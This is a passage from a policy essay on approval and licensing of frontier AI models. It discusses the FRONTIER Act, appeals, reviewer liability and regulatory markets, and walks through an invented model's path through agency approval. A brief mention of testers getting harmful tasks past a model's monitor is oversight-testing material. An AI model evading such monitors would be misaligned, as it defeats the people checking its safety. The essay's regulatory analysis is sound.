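Small changes can still add up. If a developer needs approval only for updates that raise a model's score on hacking tests by at least five points, ten updates that add two points each would raise it by 20 without needing approval. The agency should instead compare each update with the version it last approved, so that the third update, which brings the total gain to six points, needs approval. Its approval should also cover the model's safeguards, tools and permitted users, since removing a filter can matter as much as retraining the model.

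Monitoring lets the agency know when an approval no longer fits the facts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed reviewer would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. But *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the government could see a great deal yet act only on large events. It could issue an order only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. If the developer's permission depended on conditions, the agency could suspend it for a much smaller breach, such as switching off a monitor.

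### Appeal and liability

Without a right of appeal, a developer has no protection against a regulator that ignores its own criteria. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer request a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order and get a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order, although the hearing officer would also work for the Secretary. A federal court in Washington could then review a final order, which would normally stay in force during the review. The act would also forbid anyone in the federal government, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would address much of the Cato Institute's concern about political control.

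Under an approval scheme, the developer would have to show that its model meets the criteria, and on appeal the court would ask whether the agency had applied them properly and given reasons. If judges could instead decide whether the model was safe, people with even less technical knowledge than the agency would make the final decision.

Liability has to stay with the developer, so that approval does not make its engineers careless. The FRONTIER Act limits the liability of licensed reviewers but not of developers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a reviewer only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A reviewer that had followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. Few firms would take the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but this much protection leaves the loss of a licence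 as the main penalty for careless reviewing.

### What the proposals would change

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) considers licensing as one way to enforce safety standards for the most capable models. It also proposes registration, risk assessments before deployment, outside scrutiny and continued monitoring. Licensing is the closest of the main proposals to aviation because the authority could refuse a license. The paper leaves the detailed standards to a separate process, so it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how much risk is too much.

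Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the results it wants and license private regulators, and each company would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better methods, which could help in a field where officials struggle to keep up. They might also compete to be lenient, because the companies they oversee would choose and pay them.

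The FRONTIER Act's licensed reviewers, called independent verification organisations, resemble this idea. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to retain one. Each reviewer proposes its own tests and benchmarks, and the under secretary must find them adequate before granting it a licence.

A reviewer loses its licence if models it has verified fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored an adequate remedy. That gives it a strong reason to document problems. When disasters are rare, though, a lenient reviewer could go unnoticed for a long time. If it passed ten models that each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in the first year. The under secretary could order a second reviewer to repeat the work, and would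 have to do so fairly often.

These reviewers can recommend corrections but cannot refuse a release. The developer replies within 14 days, and the reviewer then gives an opinion on whether the reply is adequate. If the reviewer sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

| Proposal | Who decides? | Could they refuse? | What it supplies | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
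| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The developer, once it has joined the testing programme | Only for failing to take part | Legal bar, access, testing | No power to refuse on the results |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | Yes, by temporary order against an imminent catastrophic risk | Rules on changes, monitoring, appeal | No duty to wait for approval |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The developer, unless the government blocks a release | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Government testing, appeal | No published text or clear criterion |
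| Licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* | A public licensing authority | Yes | Legal bar, risk assessment, monitoring | Detailed acceptance criteria |
| Regulatory markets | A licensed private regulator | If the law gives it that power | Specialist staff, public goals | Independence from paying clients |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Senior managers at the developer | Yes, from inside the company | Safety case, separate vetoes | An outside decision-maker |

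It is unclear whether the American bills will pass. Bipartisan talks on AI safety in the Senate had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

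The July text would reportedly stop states from newly requiring developers to obtain approval for catastrophic risk before releasing a model. If enacted, it would block new state approval schemes without creating a federal one. Trahan's version would override only less strict state laws, which could allow states to adopt stricter ones.

### One model through three ranks

The model, the agency and all the numbers in this example are invented. By law, no approved model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 50 or more people by more than 1 in 10,000. The agency runs 40 network-attack exercises with a model's safeguards switched off.

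In January the agency approves a model called Alder for one year. Alder completes 12 of the 40 exercises. The approval requires the developer to run the model on its own computers and to check the identity of anyone who uses its security functions.

In March the developer improves Alder's Spanish and makes it cheaper to run. The new version completes 13 exercises and gains no new tools or users. A change this small needs only a notice, so the developer sends the agency its test results and releases the update the same day. Nobody at the agency signs off on the update, but its staff repeat the tests for one notice in ten.

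By June the developer wants Alder to work unattended for days on customers' computers, and the score has risen to 21. This change needs approval from the agency's director of evaluation, a technical official. The developer submits a revised safety case, and the agency's testers get a harmful task past the monitor in three of 60 attempts. The director requires the developer to close those three routes and pass a repeat test, then approves the change for six months on condition that a person confirms any session longer than eight hours.

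In October the developer applies to release Alder 2, which completes 36 exercises and finds flaws that no one had reported. Reviewers estimate that a public release with all safeguards in place would raise the yearly chance of a deadly attack by between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000. The published criteria require the worst credible estimate to be within the limit, and 1 in 2,000 is five times the limit. The application goes to the head of the agency, who has no authority to accept that risk and refuses.

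The developer returns in December with a plan to give Alder 2 only to 200 vetted organisations that defend networks. This lowers the estimated risk to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 15,000. The head may now approve the plan, and may refuse only by identifying a reasonable further precaution the developer has left out. Either way, the head publishes the reasons. In this scheme, higher-ranking officials can accept more risk, but only up to the limit the legislature set.

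### Where the scheme could break

The notice is the weakest point in the example. In June the developer could have described the new Alder as having "longer sessions" and filed it as a minor update. If the agency selected one notice in ten at random, it would have had a 90% chance of missing this one. Boeing's reports on MCAS had much the same effect, even though no one at the FAA refused to read them. The agency could give priority to notices that mention tools, permissions or running time. It would also need heavy penalties for misleading notices and a protected way for the developer's engineers to report them.

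Even a detailed application can omit test results. For example, a developer might run six tests of a safeguard and submit only the four that went well. A duty to submit all results, including those from abandoned tests, would make this omission a clear breach. Reviewers could check the submission against the company's computing records, which would show that six tests had run.

A shortage of staff creates pressure to delegate. If the agency received 60 applications a year for its two upper ranks, and each occupied ten reviewers for seven weeks, the reviews would take 4,200 reviewer-weeks, or about 90 full-time reviewers. With 40 reviewers, the size of the EU AI Office's safety staff before August 2026, the agency could do less than half of this work. The rest would go to private reviewers or, as at the FAA, to the developer's own employees, and after some years the agency might have no one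 left who could check their findings.

The agency can reasonably delegate routine tests, but it should not delegate any application that reaches its head. It should choose the private reviewer itself and bill the developer. It should also repeat some of the delegated work each year and publish how much it delegates, so that legislators can see if the share grows.

Deadlines for the agency's decisions also cause problems. Developers need them because a leading model may be out of date in two months. But if an application succeeds automatically when the agency misses its deadline, staff shortages could lead to approvals that nobody decided to grant, and developers would have a reason to file long applications just before the holidays. If the application fails automatically, the government can block a model by cutting the agency's budget, without giving a reason that a court could review.

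OpenAI's guidelines say a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert within a set time, according to IT之家. A similar rule for approvals would keep the model off the market when a deadline passes and send the application to the next rank up, with a short deadline. If the head of the agency also missed the deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, though the court could not order an approval.
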